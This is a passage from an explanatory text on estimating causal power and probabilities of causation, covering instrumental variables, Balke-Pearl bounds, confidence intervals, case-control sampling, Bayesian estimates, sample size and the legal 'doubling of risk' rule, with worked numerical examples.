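Biostatisticians already had this result in another form. In 1989 James Robins introduced structural mean models, which compare the outcomes of people who received a treatment with the outcomes the same people would have had without it. A multiplicative structural mean model expresses the comparison as a ratio and assumes that this ratio is the same whatever the value of the instrument. Hernán and Robins give the solution for a yes-or-no treatment and instrument. If Y is the outcome and R is the ratio of its frequency with C to its frequency without C, among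 cases that have C, then

1/R = 1 − [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] / [P(Y = 1, C = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1, C = 1 | Z = 0)]

To get causal power from this, let Y be the absence of the effect. In the town, 220 of the uninvited people have no job, and 20 of those 220 took the course. Of the invited people, 170 have no job, and 70 of those 170 took the course. The formula gives 1 − (170 − 220)/(70 − 20) = 2, so R is 0.5. Because Y is the absence of the effect, R is a survival ratio equal to 1 − p, so the causal power p is 0.5.

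Van der Laan and colleagues note that results for the relative risk of an event carry over directly to the relative risk of avoiding it. For a cause that produces the effect, multiplying the chance of avoiding the effect by 1 − p always gives a valid probability, whereas a relative risk of 2 would raise a risk of 0.6 to an impossible 1.2.

*One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026) describes packages that fit these models in studies that use genetic variants as instruments. In its demonstration, the true risk ratio is 1.3 and the estimate is 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.12 to 1.37. To estimate causal power, a researcher would enter the absence of the effect as the outcome.

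The method needs records of Z, C and E for the same people. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) points out that researchers using simpler ratio methods can instead take the influence of Z on C from one study and the influence of Z on E from another, which is convenient in genetics. The ratio formula for causal power can also combine two studies this way, but it gives the wrong answer.

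When the instrument is weak, meaning Z hardly changes C, the difference in the denominator is close to zero. *Lack of Identification in Semiparametric Instrumental Variable Models With Binary Outcomes* shows that the equations researchers solve for the risk ratio may then have no solution or several solutions.

### When the link is not independent

The noisy-OR model implies the constant-ratio assumption, because if q is independent of everything else, C reduces the chance of escaping the effect by the same proportion in every group. But the assumption can easily be false. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* gives the example of a gene variant that discourages drinking, which researchers use as an instrument for the effect of alcohol on blood pressure. The method assumes that alcohol has the same relative effect on heavy drinkers with and without the variant, but people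 who drink heavily despite the variant may differ from other heavy drinkers in ways that change that effect.

Suppose relatives in the trade also help people make use of the course, so that it works for 75% of people with a relative and 25% of the others. Its average power is still 0.5. The invitation now raises the number of people with jobs from 110 to 145, and the corrected formula gives 35/100 = 0.35. This is too low for the town as a whole, because most of the people the invitation persuaded to enrol have no relative in the trade.

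The figure of 0.35 still has a clear meaning if we assume that Z never deters anyone from C. Everyone then either takes C only if Z is present, takes it either way, or never takes it. Statisticians call the first group compliers. *Identification of causal effects on binary outcomes using structural mean models* (Clarke and Windmeijer, 2010) shows that, under this assumption, the multiplicative estimator gives the correct relative risk for the compliers, even if the ratio is different for other people. Applied to the absence of a job, the estimator gives Cheng's formula for the compliers alone.

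The original table has 120 compliers. Without the course, 100 of them would have no job, and with it, 50 would have no job, so their survival ratio is 0.5. These numbers come from subtracting one column of the table from the other and require no assumption about how well the course works for different people.

Clarke and Windmeijer think the assumption of a constant ratio is very hard to justify in any other way. They show that it fails in an ordinary model where the hidden influences on the treatment and on the outcome are correlated and normally distributed, and that assuming a constant difference or a constant odds ratio fails there too. Hernán and Robins explain that data from an instrument with two values cannot test the assumption, because the instrument provides one equation, while allowing the ratio to differ between those values creates two unknowns. An instrument with three values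 provides two equations, so researchers who assume a constant ratio can check whether the two agree.

#### The standard instrumental estimate

The usual instrumental estimate divides the change in E by the change in C. For the course, this is 50/120, or about 0.42, which is a contrast and not a causal power. It is correct for the compliers, whose job rate would rise from 20/120 to 70/120. It would be correct for everyone if the course raised the job rate by the same amount in every group. But if everyone in the town took the course, the rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.625, a contrast of 0.375. The contrast is larger among the compliers because relatives find jobs for a smaller share of them than of the whole town, so the course can make a difference for a larger share.

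Hernán and Robins show that, except in trivial cases, the effect cannot be constant both as a difference and as a ratio, so researchers have to choose which to assume. The noisy-OR model justifies assuming a constant ratio of escape rates. Researchers who doubt that model have no particular reason to prefer either assumption.

#### Assumptions about how people come to have C

Researchers can instead assume, as Liu, Park and colleagues (2025) do in *The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model*, that the probability of C is the product of two quantities, one that depends on Z and one that depends on the hidden cause. *The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (2026) notes that this can happen when C requires two independent mechanisms, one set off by Z and one by the hidden cause. Under this assumption, researchers can calculate how often the people who have C would have shown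 the effect without it. For the course, the result is (40 − 20)/(200 − 80), or 0.17.

That is wrong for the town, where relatives find jobs for 100 of the 280 people who enrol, or 36%. The assumption fails because either an invitation or a relative is enough to make someone enrol, so the two mechanisms combine as an OR. The probability of *not* enrolling does multiply, so one can exchange the roles of people with and without the course, and calculate how often the people who did not enrol would have found a job if they had. This gives (130 − 60)/120, or 0.58, which is correct. Their actual job rate is 0.17, so Cheng's formula gives a power of 0.5 for them.

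This approach extends the estimate from the compliers to everyone who did not enrol, including people who ignored the invitation. It also does not assume that the course works equally well for people with and without a relative. However, researchers need to know whether the instrument and the hidden cause combine as an AND or as an OR, and Liu and colleagues say that nobody can test their assumption from the data.

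### When the instrument is invalid

All these methods fail if Z influences E other than through C. Suppose the invitation also lists vacancies, and the list alone gets jobs for 10% of the people who receive it. The corrected formula then gives 67/110, or 0.61, instead of 0.5. Hernán and Robins conclude that using an instrument replaces one unverifiable assumption, that C is unconfounded, with others, such as that Z has no direct effect on E. Data can sometimes contradict the assumptions about an instrument, but in most cases false assumptions pass the available tests even in an infinite sample.

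The anti-inflammatory study shows how hard this can be to judge. The instrumental estimate was −1.81, which was further from the randomized trial's −0.47 than the conventional estimate of 0.07 was. Adjusting for recorded confounders had moved the conventional estimate only from 0.10 to 0.07. Chance aside, if the instrumental estimate was right, unrecorded confounding must have been far larger than recorded confounding. Hernán and Robins suggest that the instrument may have been invalid instead.

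### Bounds without the noisy-OR assumption

A valid instrument gives some information even when researchers assume nothing about how C and the background combine. In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the narrowest possible bounds on the contrast between everyone having C and nobody having it. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) shows that when Z never deters anyone from having C, researchers can find these bounds by filling in the most extreme possible values for the unknown quantities. The table does this for the 320 uninvited people.

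| Group | People | Jobs if none took the course | Jobs if all took the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol only if invited | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| Enrol either way | 80 | unknown, 0 to 80 | 60 |
| Never enrol | 120 | 20 | unknown, 0 to 120 |

Between 40 and 120 people would have jobs without the course, and between 130 and 250 would have jobs with it. The contrast is therefore between 10/320 (0.03) and 210/320 (0.66), and the true value is 0.375. The width of this range is the share of people whom the invitation does not influence, 200/320. Without the instrument, the data on the uninvited people would allow any contrast from −0.19 to 0.81.

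The data show that the course helps on average, but not by how much. Assuming that it never prevents anyone from getting a job raises the lower bound to 0.16. Of the 200 uninvited people with neither the course nor a job, 100 enrol only if invited, and the course would get jobs for 50 of them. The other 100 never enrol, and it might get jobs for anywhere from none to all of them. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency for the uninvited people therefore lies between 50/200 and 150/200, or 0.25 and 0.75. The noisy-OR model gives a single figure, 0.5, because it assumes that the course works as well on people who never enrol as on people who enrol only if invited.

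The bounds are narrower when fewer people are unaffected by the instrument. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* (2015) applies them to a trial of colorectal cancer screening in which people either attended only if invited or never attended. If nobody in the town enrolled uninvited, the middle row of the table would be empty, and only the people who never enrol would contribute uncertainty.

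Recording more about each person can also narrow the bounds. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) calculates them separately for people who share the same recorded characteristics and then averages them, which can give much narrower bounds than a single calculation for the whole population. Researchers can also combine an instrument with a sensitivity analysis. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) sets a limit on how strong the hidden confounding could be and calculates the narrowest bounds consistent with that limit and the instrument. As the limit rises, the bounds widen towards those that the instrument gives on its own.

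## How much data an estimate needs

Even when the exact frequencies would determine causal power, researchers have only counts from a limited number of cases, and chance can distort these. In 1798 the physician James Currie described a contagious fever that struck 16 people and killed two. He doused seven of the patients with cold water, and all seven recovered. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) quotes his account as an example of causal reasoning from before modern statistics. If the other nine patients were untreated, the formula gives cold water a preventive power of 1. But if the water had no effect, both deaths would still have been among those nine 30% of the time by chance.

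### An interval for causal power

Griffiths and Tenenbaum show that Cheng's formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of p under the noisy-OR model, meaning the value that makes the observed counts most probable. The counts are most probable when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies, and setting w to P0 and p to (P1 − P0)/(1 − P0) makes them equal. This works only if P1 is at least P0, because p cannot be negative. If P1 is lower, the maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 0, and that of w is the rate of the effect in both groups combined.

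To get a margin of error, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the survival ratio, (1 − P1)/(1 − P0). Let n1 and n0 be the numbers of cases with and without C. The variance of the logarithm is approximately

P1 / [n1(1 − P1)] + P0 / [n0(1 − P0)]

Each term comes from the variance of an observed proportion, P(1 − P)/n. Taking the logarithm turns the error into a proportional error, which divides the variance by (1 − P)². The two terms add because the groups are separate samples.

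In the main example, with 100 cases in each group, the survival ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.693. The variance of the logarithm is 0.6/40 + 0.2/80 = 0.0175, so the standard error is 0.132. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.952 to −0.434, which corresponds to survival ratios from 0.39 to 0.65. Subtracting these ratios from 1 gives a causal power between 0.35 and 0.61.

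The rates from the asbestos example, 0.95 and 0.90, also give an estimate of 0.5. But with 100 cases in each group, the variance is 0.95/5 + 0.90/10 = 0.28, and the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.82. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.31 to 0.64. It would take 1,600 in each group to match the main example's precision with 100.

The difference comes from the number of cases that escape the effect. Each term of the variance is 1 divided by the number of escapes, minus 1 divided by the number of cases. In the asbestos study of 200 people, only five smokers and ten nonsmokers avoid cancer, so the precision of the estimate depends mostly on those 15 people.

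Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, found that entomologists using Abbott's formula were correcting the death rate for natural deaths but keeping the variance of the uncorrected rate, which made their results look too reliable. For Finney's beetles, with the observed natural death rate of 16%, the corrected estimate is 0.36. Its interval is 0.27 to 0.44 with the uncorrected variance and 0.23 to 0.46 with the correct one. The correct interval is wider because it includes the sampling error of the control group, and because dividing by 1 − P0 magnifies the error in both groups.

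#### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

These intervals allow only for chance. Without monotonicity, the main example shows only that the probability of sufficiency is between 0.5 and 0.75, and sampling error widens that range. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) discusses intervals for a related quantity that data can only bound. When the bounds are far apart, it is enough to extend each end by about 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96, because the true value cannot be close to both bounds and an error is therefore likely at only one end. In the main example with 100 cases in each group, this gives an interval from about 0.38 to 0.88. With a million cases in each group, the interval would shrink to about 0.5 to 0.75, and more data would not narrow it further.

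### Negative estimates

The lower end of the asbestos interval, −0.41, is not a possible causal power. It corresponds to a survival ratio of 1.41, which means people with C avoid the effect more often than people without it. This could happen because C prevents the effect, because of confounding, or by chance.

The number −0.41 also makes the possible prevention look much stronger than it is. If the base rate is 0.90, a survival ratio of 1.41 implies that the effect occurs in about 86% of cases with C, so the preventive power is only (0.90 − 0.86)/0.90, or about 0.05. Researchers can avoid this confusion by converting negative estimates to the preventive scale, as the combined measure that Huitfeldt and colleagues describe does automatically.

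If there is good reason to believe that C never prevents the effect (monotonicity), the interval can be cut off at 0. The asbestos interval then runs from 0 to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues describe an interval restricted in this way to values from 0 to 1. The cut cannot exclude the true value if the assumption is correct, but it can hide evidence that the assumption is wrong, so it is better to report the original interval as well.

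Suppose that the effect occurs in 18 of 100 cases with C and 20 of 100 without it. The estimate is −0.025, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.10. This is consistent with a cause that does nothing or produces the effect weakly, and a researcher who rules out prevention can report an estimate of 0 and an upper limit of 0.10. But if the effect occurs in 20 of 100 cases with C and 60 of 100 without it, the whole interval is below 0, from −1.59 to −0.54. Cutting it at 0 would leave nothing. These are the frequencies from the headache example, so if there is no confounding, the researcher should report the preventive power of 0.67 instead, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.78. (The interval comes from the logarithm of P1/P0, whose variance has the same form as before with P and 1 − P exchanged.)

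Setting negative estimates to 0 also introduces a small upward bias, because it raises estimates that fall below 0 by chance but leaves the high ones unchanged. Averages of several small studies should therefore use the original estimates, including the negative ones. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) reports simulations of a probability of sufficiency whose true value was 0.097. The estimate was 0.103 with 100 cases (interval 0 to 0.318) and 0.094 with 10,000 cases (interval 0.076 to 0.113).

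### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts from the effect. Researchers recruit a chosen number of people who have a disease and a chosen number who do not, and then find out how many in each group were exposed to C. This saves a lot of work when the disease is rare. But the researchers choose how common the disease is in their sample, so they cannot use the sample to estimate how common it is among exposed or unexposed people in the population.

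Suppose that half of a population has C and that the rates are those of the main example, so the true power is 0.5. Then 75% of people with the effect have C, as do a third of people without the effect. If researchers recruit 100 people with the effect and 100 without it, the effect occurs in 69% of participants with C and 27% of those without C, and Cheng's formula gives 0.58. If they recruit 300 people without the effect, the formula gives 0.36.

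The odds ratio does not have this problem. It is the odds of having C among people with the effect, divided by the same odds among people without it. Here it is (75/25)/(33.3/66.7) = 6, however many people the researchers recruit from each group. It also equals the odds ratio in the whole population, (0.6/0.4)/(0.2/0.8) = 6. Writing OR for the odds ratio, the survival ratio is 1/[1 + P0(OR − 1)], so

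p = P0(OR − 1) / [1 + P0(OR − 1)]

The odds ratio therefore gives causal power only together with a base rate from elsewhere. An odds ratio of 6 is compatible with very different powers:

| Base rate, P0 | Causal power if the odds ratio is 6 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |

Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, correct for case-control sampling with an outside estimate of how common the disease is. They use data from four African countries on 4,266 young children with moderate to severe diarrhoea and 6,000 without it. Rotavirus was present in 752 of the children with diarrhoea and 287 of those without. Based on earlier research and expert opinion, they assume that 8% of children in the population have such diarrhoea. They weight the sample to match that figure, so each child with diarrhoea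 counts for about an eighth as much as a child without it.

With these weights, and without adjusting for age or other confounders, diarrhoea occurs in 24.3% of children with rotavirus and 7.0% of children without it. The causal power of rotavirus is therefore (0.243 − 0.070)/(1 − 0.070), or about 0.19. To test their assumption, Sui and colleagues also let the population rate vary around 8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The causal power would be 0.09 if the rate were 3.4%, two standard deviations below 8%, and 0.27 if it were 12.6%, two standard deviations above.

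Estimating causal power requires the base rate even when the disease is rare, although some other quantities can be estimated without it. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, P1/P0. *Causal Inference under Outcome-Based Sampling with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2020) notes that case-control data generally do not determine the causal risk ratio unless the disease is rare or its frequency is known. Under monotonicity, the but-for probability depends on this ratio, so it is much less sensitive to the assumed frequency than causal power is. In the rotavirus data, the same change from 3.4% to 12.6% lowers the but-for probability only from 0.74 to 0.68. Causal power is approximately P0(OR − 1) for a rare disease, so doubling the assumed base rate nearly doubles the estimate.

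### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The simplest prior is uniform, treating every base rate and every causal power from 0 to 1 as equally probable. A computer can draw many pairs of w and p from this prior, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and use the weighted pairs to approximate the updated distribution, called the posterior.

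For the main example with 100 cases in each group, the posterior mean of causal power is 0.49, and 95% of the probability lies between 0.35 and 0.62, almost the same as before. For the asbestos rates, the mean is 0.45 and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The prior excludes negative values, so the lower end of 0.04 is not evidence that C works. Even before there are any data, the uniform prior gives an interval from 0.025 to 0.975. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assess separately whether C works at all, by comparing this model with one in which C has no influence on E.

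The Bayesian estimate is most useful near the boundaries. If the effect occurs in all 100 cases with C and in 20 of the 100 cases without it, the formula gives a power of 1, but the variance formula divides by zero. The posterior gives a 95% probability that the power is above 0.96.

The number of cases in which C could visibly produce the effect also distinguishes between results for which the formula gives the same estimate. Griffiths and Tenenbaum discuss experiments with eight cases in each group and a contrast of zero. If the effect never occurs without C, there are eight chances for C to produce it visibly. If it occurs in six of the eight cases without C, there are only about two, and a zero contrast could easily be a coincidence.

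| Effect with C | Effect without C | Cheng's formula | Posterior mean of causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | undefined | 0.55 |

In the last row, the posterior is still spread widely between 0 and 1, as the prior was, with a slight tilt towards high values. Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain that the true base rate might be a little below 1, in which case a strong C would help to explain why the effect never failed to occur. Adding data barely changes this. With 100 of 100 in both groups, the mean is 0.56 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.98. This estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, so reporting only the mean would give the false impression that the study had measured the strength of C.

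### Choosing the setting and the sample size

The base rate strongly affects precision, so it is worth choosing in advance where possible. The table shows a cause with a power of 0.5 at four base rates. The last column gives the approximate number of cases needed in each group to estimate the power to within 0.05.

| Base rate, P0 | Effect with C, P1 | Interval with 100 in each group | Needed in each group |
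|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.61 | 670 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 1,540 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.41 to 0.82 | 10,800 |

Researchers should therefore test a producing cause where the effect is otherwise rare if they cannot follow Cheng's advice to test it where the other causes are absent. The table also applies to a preventive cause with a power of 0.5 if the base rates are changed to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so they should test a preventive cause where the effect is otherwise common.

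Sample-size rules for other causal quantities can be misleading here. In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Tianyuan Cheng (not Patricia Cheng), Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cases are enough to estimate bounds on the share of people who would show the effect only with C. For a margin of error of 0.05, they require 1,921 cases in an experiment and another 1,921 in a survey, whatever the true frequencies. In their simulations, estimates from 120 cases varied widely, while those from 1,921 stayed close to the true bounds. They also report an average error below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so it is a poor guide to how far off a single study might be.

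One sample size rule can cover every case for their quantity because the variance of a proportion is never more than 1/(4n). By the same reasoning, 769 cases in each group are always enough to estimate the contrast to within 0.05. No fixed sample size is always enough for causal power, because dividing by 1 − P0 can magnify the error without limit as the base rate P0 approaches 1. Researchers therefore need a rough estimate of the base rate before choosing a sample size, which they can get from a small pilot study in which C is absent.

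Including more cases with C than without it also helps a little. When C produces the effect, fewer cases with C lack the effect, so that group contributes more to the variance. In the main example, the best division of 200 cases is 142 with C and 58 without it, which improves precision as much as adding 35 cases to an evenly divided study. Choosing a setting with a lower base rate can help much more. Estimating a power of 0.5 takes 16 times as many cases at a base rate of 0.9 as at 0.2.

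## Deciding whether the cause produced the effect in a given case

Courts and accident investigators usually start from a single case in which C and E have both occurred, and want to know whether C was responsible. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, call this specific causation. Epidemiology mostly deals with general causation, which is whether something can cause a disease. Frequencies can give only a probability that C was responsible, and that probability depends on what "responsible" means.

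### Two meanings of responsibility

In the main example, C has a causal power of 0.5 and background causes produce the effect in 20% of cases. Under the noisy-OR model, the 60 cases with both C and the effect divide as follows.

| What produced the effect | Calculation | Cases | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40 | 0.667 |
| The background alone | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10 | 0.167 |
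| Both | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10 | 0.167 |

Without C, the effect would have been absent only in the 40 cases that C alone produced. The but-for probability, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without C, is therefore 40/60, or 0.667. In general,

but-for probability = (P1 − P0) / P1 = 1 − P0/P1

But in 10 cases both C and the background produced the effect. The probability that C produced the effect, whether or not the background also did, is 50/60, or 0.833. In general it is p/P1.

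This difference can decide a lawsuit. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more probable than not. Suppose an illness strikes 72% of people exposed to a chemical and 40% of people who are not. The but-for probability is 1 − 0.40/0.72 = 0.44. The causal power of the chemical is 0.32/0.60 = 0.53, so the probability that it produced the illness in an exposed person who became ill is 0.53/0.72 = 0.74. The claimant loses if the court uses the first probability and wins if it uses the second.

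The gap is even wider in Glymour and Cheng's asbestos population, where 95% of smokers and 90% of nonsmokers get lung cancer. For a smoker with lung cancer, the but-for probability is only 0.05, but the probability that smoking produced the cancer is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. In about half of the smokers with cancer, smoking and the other causes were each sufficient. Neither passes the but-for test in those people, because the cancer would have occurred even if one of the two had been absent.

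According to *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008), courts typically ask the but-for question, for example whether a person's cancer would have occurred without exposure to the solvent TCE. This question is also easier to answer from data than whether C produced the effect. Tian and Pearl's theorem gives the but-for probability assuming only monotonicity and no confounding, whereas the probability that C produced the effect, p/P1, depends on everything the estimate of causal power depends on. If the link variable and the background may be dependent, p/P1 could be anything from the but-for probability to 1. If an unobserved preventer works in 20% of the cases in the main example, C's power is 0.67 and p/P1 rises from 0.83 to 0.89, while the but-for probability stays at 0.67.

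### Leukaemia after the Nevada tests

Glymour illustrates the but-for probability with figures from a textbook, Finkelstein and Levin's *Statistics for Lawyers*. The figures compare leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah with high or low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. A person-year is one child followed for one year.

| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia deaths | 30 | 16 |
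| Person-years | 691,300 | 590,100 |
| Deaths per 100,000 person-years | 4.34 | 2.71 |

If the children with high exposure had died at the low-exposure rate, about 18.7 of them would have died instead of 30. The other 11.3 deaths would not have occurred without high exposure, so the but-for probability for a child who had high exposure and died is 11.3/30, or about 0.375.

A health department might instead ask what share of all 46 deaths would not have occurred if no child had had high exposure. This is 11.3/46, or 0.245. Epidemiologists call it the population attributable fraction:

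population attributable fraction = (P1 − P0) × P(C) / P(E)

The share of all effects that would not have occurred without C equals the but-for probability multiplied by the share of effects that occur in cases with C, so it depends on how common C is. In the main example, it is 0.5 if half of all cases have C and 0.17 if a tenth do, while the but-for probability is 0.667 either way.

Glymour shows that both formulas also hold in the framework where people differ in how they respond to causes, even if some people get the disease only when C and another cause are both present. Removing C would prevent the disease in those people, so the formulas count all of their cases as due to C, although removing the other cause would also have prevented them.

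Leukaemia is so rare that almost no child would have had it from both fallout and another cause, if the causes work independently. The probability that high exposure produced the death is then also about 0.375. So when the causes are independent, the choice between the two probabilities matters mostly for common effects.

The figure of 0.375 is very uncertain. With only 46 deaths, a 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.87 to 2.94, which is compatible with but-for probabilities from zero to 0.66. The comparison group also had some exposure. If fallout caused some of its 16 deaths, the but-for probability is higher for fallout as a whole than for high exposure compared with low exposure.

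### The rule that the risk must double

The ratio P1/P0 is the *relative risk*. Since the but-for probability is 1 − P0/P1, it exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some American courts have turned this into a rule. In 1982 a federal court in California considered people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court ruled that a claimant met the burden of proof if the disorder began at a time after vaccination when vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, according to the passage quoted in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog. In 1994 the first edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, gave the threshold as "a relative risk greater than 2.0". Tortini reports that defence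 lawyers quickly adopted the threshold as a requirement for claimants. Not every court accepted it. In 1999 an appeals court rejected the trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

The rule is sound in one direction. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a but-for probability above one half. A relative risk below 2 guarantees the opposite only if C never prevents the effect. Tian and Pearl show that, without this assumption, the bounds are

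max(0, P1 − P0) / P1 ≤ but-for probability ≤ min(P1, 1 − P0) / P1

When C raises the frequency of the effect, the usual formula gives the lower bound on the but-for probability. If C also protects some people, the but-for probability is higher. In the main example, it could be anywhere from 0.667 to 1. For the chemical that raises the illness rate from 40% to 72%, the range is 0.44 to 0.83. Although the relative risk there is only 1.8, a court could not conclude that causation is improbable without reason to think the chemical never protects anyone.

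*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows how recording more about people can narrow the range of possible values for the but-for probability. In its example, 36% of people who take a treatment recover, compared with 18% of those who do not. The relative risk is 2, and the but-for probability for someone who took the treatment and recovered is between 0.5 and 1. The researchers then divide people by a characteristic that half of them have.

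| | Recover with treatment | Recover without it | But-for probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 18% | 0.5 to 1 |
| People with the characteristic | 60% | 12% | 0.8 to 1 |
| People without it | 12% | 24% | 0 to 1 |

The treatment makes recovery less likely for people without the characteristic, so the overall figures understate how much it helps people with it. The second row applies to a patient known to have the characteristic. Even if nobody knows whether the patient has it, the lower bound rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because the treatment produces at least 48 extra recoveries per 100 people with the characteristic, or 24 per 100 people overall, out of the 36 who recover.

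### Causes that hasten the effect

A cause may also bring forward an effect that would have come later anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, including six in the last five years. Without the exposure there would have been 18 cases. The but-for probability over the 20 years is (24 − 18)/24, or 0.25.

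Greenland and Robins give two biological explanations that fit these numbers. Radiation may have caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six soldiers and had no influence on the other 18. Or it may have "aged" everyone by five years, so that each case appeared five years early. Without the exposure, the six latest cases would have appeared after the 20-year period ended, and the other 18 would still have appeared within it, but later. In the second explanation, radiation contributed to all 24 cases.

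Given a good comparison group, epidemiologists can estimate the 18 cases to expect without exposure, but not how many of those 18 radiation hastened. This is the same problem as the dependence between q and B. In the ageing example, radiation also worked in every soldier who would have developed leukaemia anyway, so the probability that radiation contributed is 1. In the mutation example it is 0.25, the same as the but-for probability. Leukaemia is rare, so the noisy-OR model would give a figure close to 0.25, but only because it assumes that hardly anyone responds to both causes.

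The but-for probability also depends on the length of follow-up. For people born in 1860 who caught rabies, the disease was almost certainly the cause of death. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so over that period the but-for probability is 0. Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, whether he would otherwise have lived for ten seconds or 70 years. They accept that the probability of causation is therefore unsuitable for some purposes, because it ignores how much the exposure shortened life.

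Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) responds that researchers can calculate relative risks within specific periods after exposure. In another post, Tortini argues that the burden of proof remains on the claimant, and that studies can be adapted when there is serious evidence that timing matters. Analysing separate periods helps to detect hastening, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose the first 18 cases in the ageing example are split evenly between years 5 to 10 and years 10 to 15. Moving each case five years later gives the numbers to expect without exposure.

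| Years after the test | Cases with exposure | Cases without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 to 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 to 20 | 6 | 9 |

The relative risk is infinite in years 5 to 10, about 1 in years 10 to 15 and about 0.67 in years 15 to 20. A court that applied the doubling rule to each period would reject 15 of the 24 claims, although radiation made all 24 cases occur earlier. Greenland and Robins note that an exposure that never prevents a disease can appear protective in some periods, because people it affected early are no longer at risk later.

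Using death rates instead of the number of deaths does not remove the ambiguity either. If an exposure halves everyone's remaining lifetime, and the death rate is constant over time, the exposure doubles the rate. The formula then gives 0.5, although the exposure hastened every death. After a period equal to the average remaining lifetime without exposure, 86% of exposed people and 63% of unexposed people have died, which gives a but-for probability of 0.27. Whether someone whose illness came five years early deserves compensation, and how much, is a legal question. A court that applies the doubling rule answers it by counting only the cases that would not have occurred within the study period.

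### Combining an experiment with a survey

All these formulas assume that people with C would otherwise have shown the effect as often as people without it. In the town with the training course, this was false because everyone who enrolled uninvited had a relative in the trade. Of the 320 uninvited people, 100 had jobs, and 60 of those had taken the course. For someone who took the course and found a job, the job rates with and without the course give a but-for probability of 1 − 0.167/0.75 = 0.78, which is too high.

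An experiment can correct this. When researchers assign places by coin toss, 25% of people without the course find a job. If none of the 320 people had taken the course, there would therefore have been 80 with jobs instead of 100. If the course never prevents anyone from finding a job, the 20 missing jobs must all belong to the 60 people who took the course and have jobs. The but-for probability is 20/60, or 0.33. Tian and Pearl's general formula, which requires monotonicity but allows confounding, is

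but-for probability = [P(E) − P(E if nobody had C)] / P(C and E)

They also write it as the usual formula plus a correction:

but-for probability = (P1 − P0)/P1 + [P0 − P(E if nobody had C)] / P(C and E)

For the course, the correction is (0.167 − 0.25)/0.1875, or −0.44. The survey's estimate of how often people would find a job without the course was off by only 0.083, but dividing by the share of people who took the course and found a job makes this error more than five times larger. If the course might also prevent some people from finding a job, the but-for probability lies between 0.33 and 0.67.

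The correction can also raise the figure. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug for his symptoms. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The manufacturer could argue that the but-for probability is therefore only 2/16, or 0.125. In a survey of patients who made their own choice, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 nonusers. From the survey alone, the drug seems to protect people.

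The trial and the survey together give the opposite answer. If none of the 2,000 patients in the survey had taken the drug, the trial implies that 28 of them would have died. The nonusers account for all 28 deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and the but-for probability for Mr. A is 1. The explanation is that terminally ill patients, who would have died anyway, were avoiding the drug. Tian and Pearl reach this result without assuming that the drug never prevents death.

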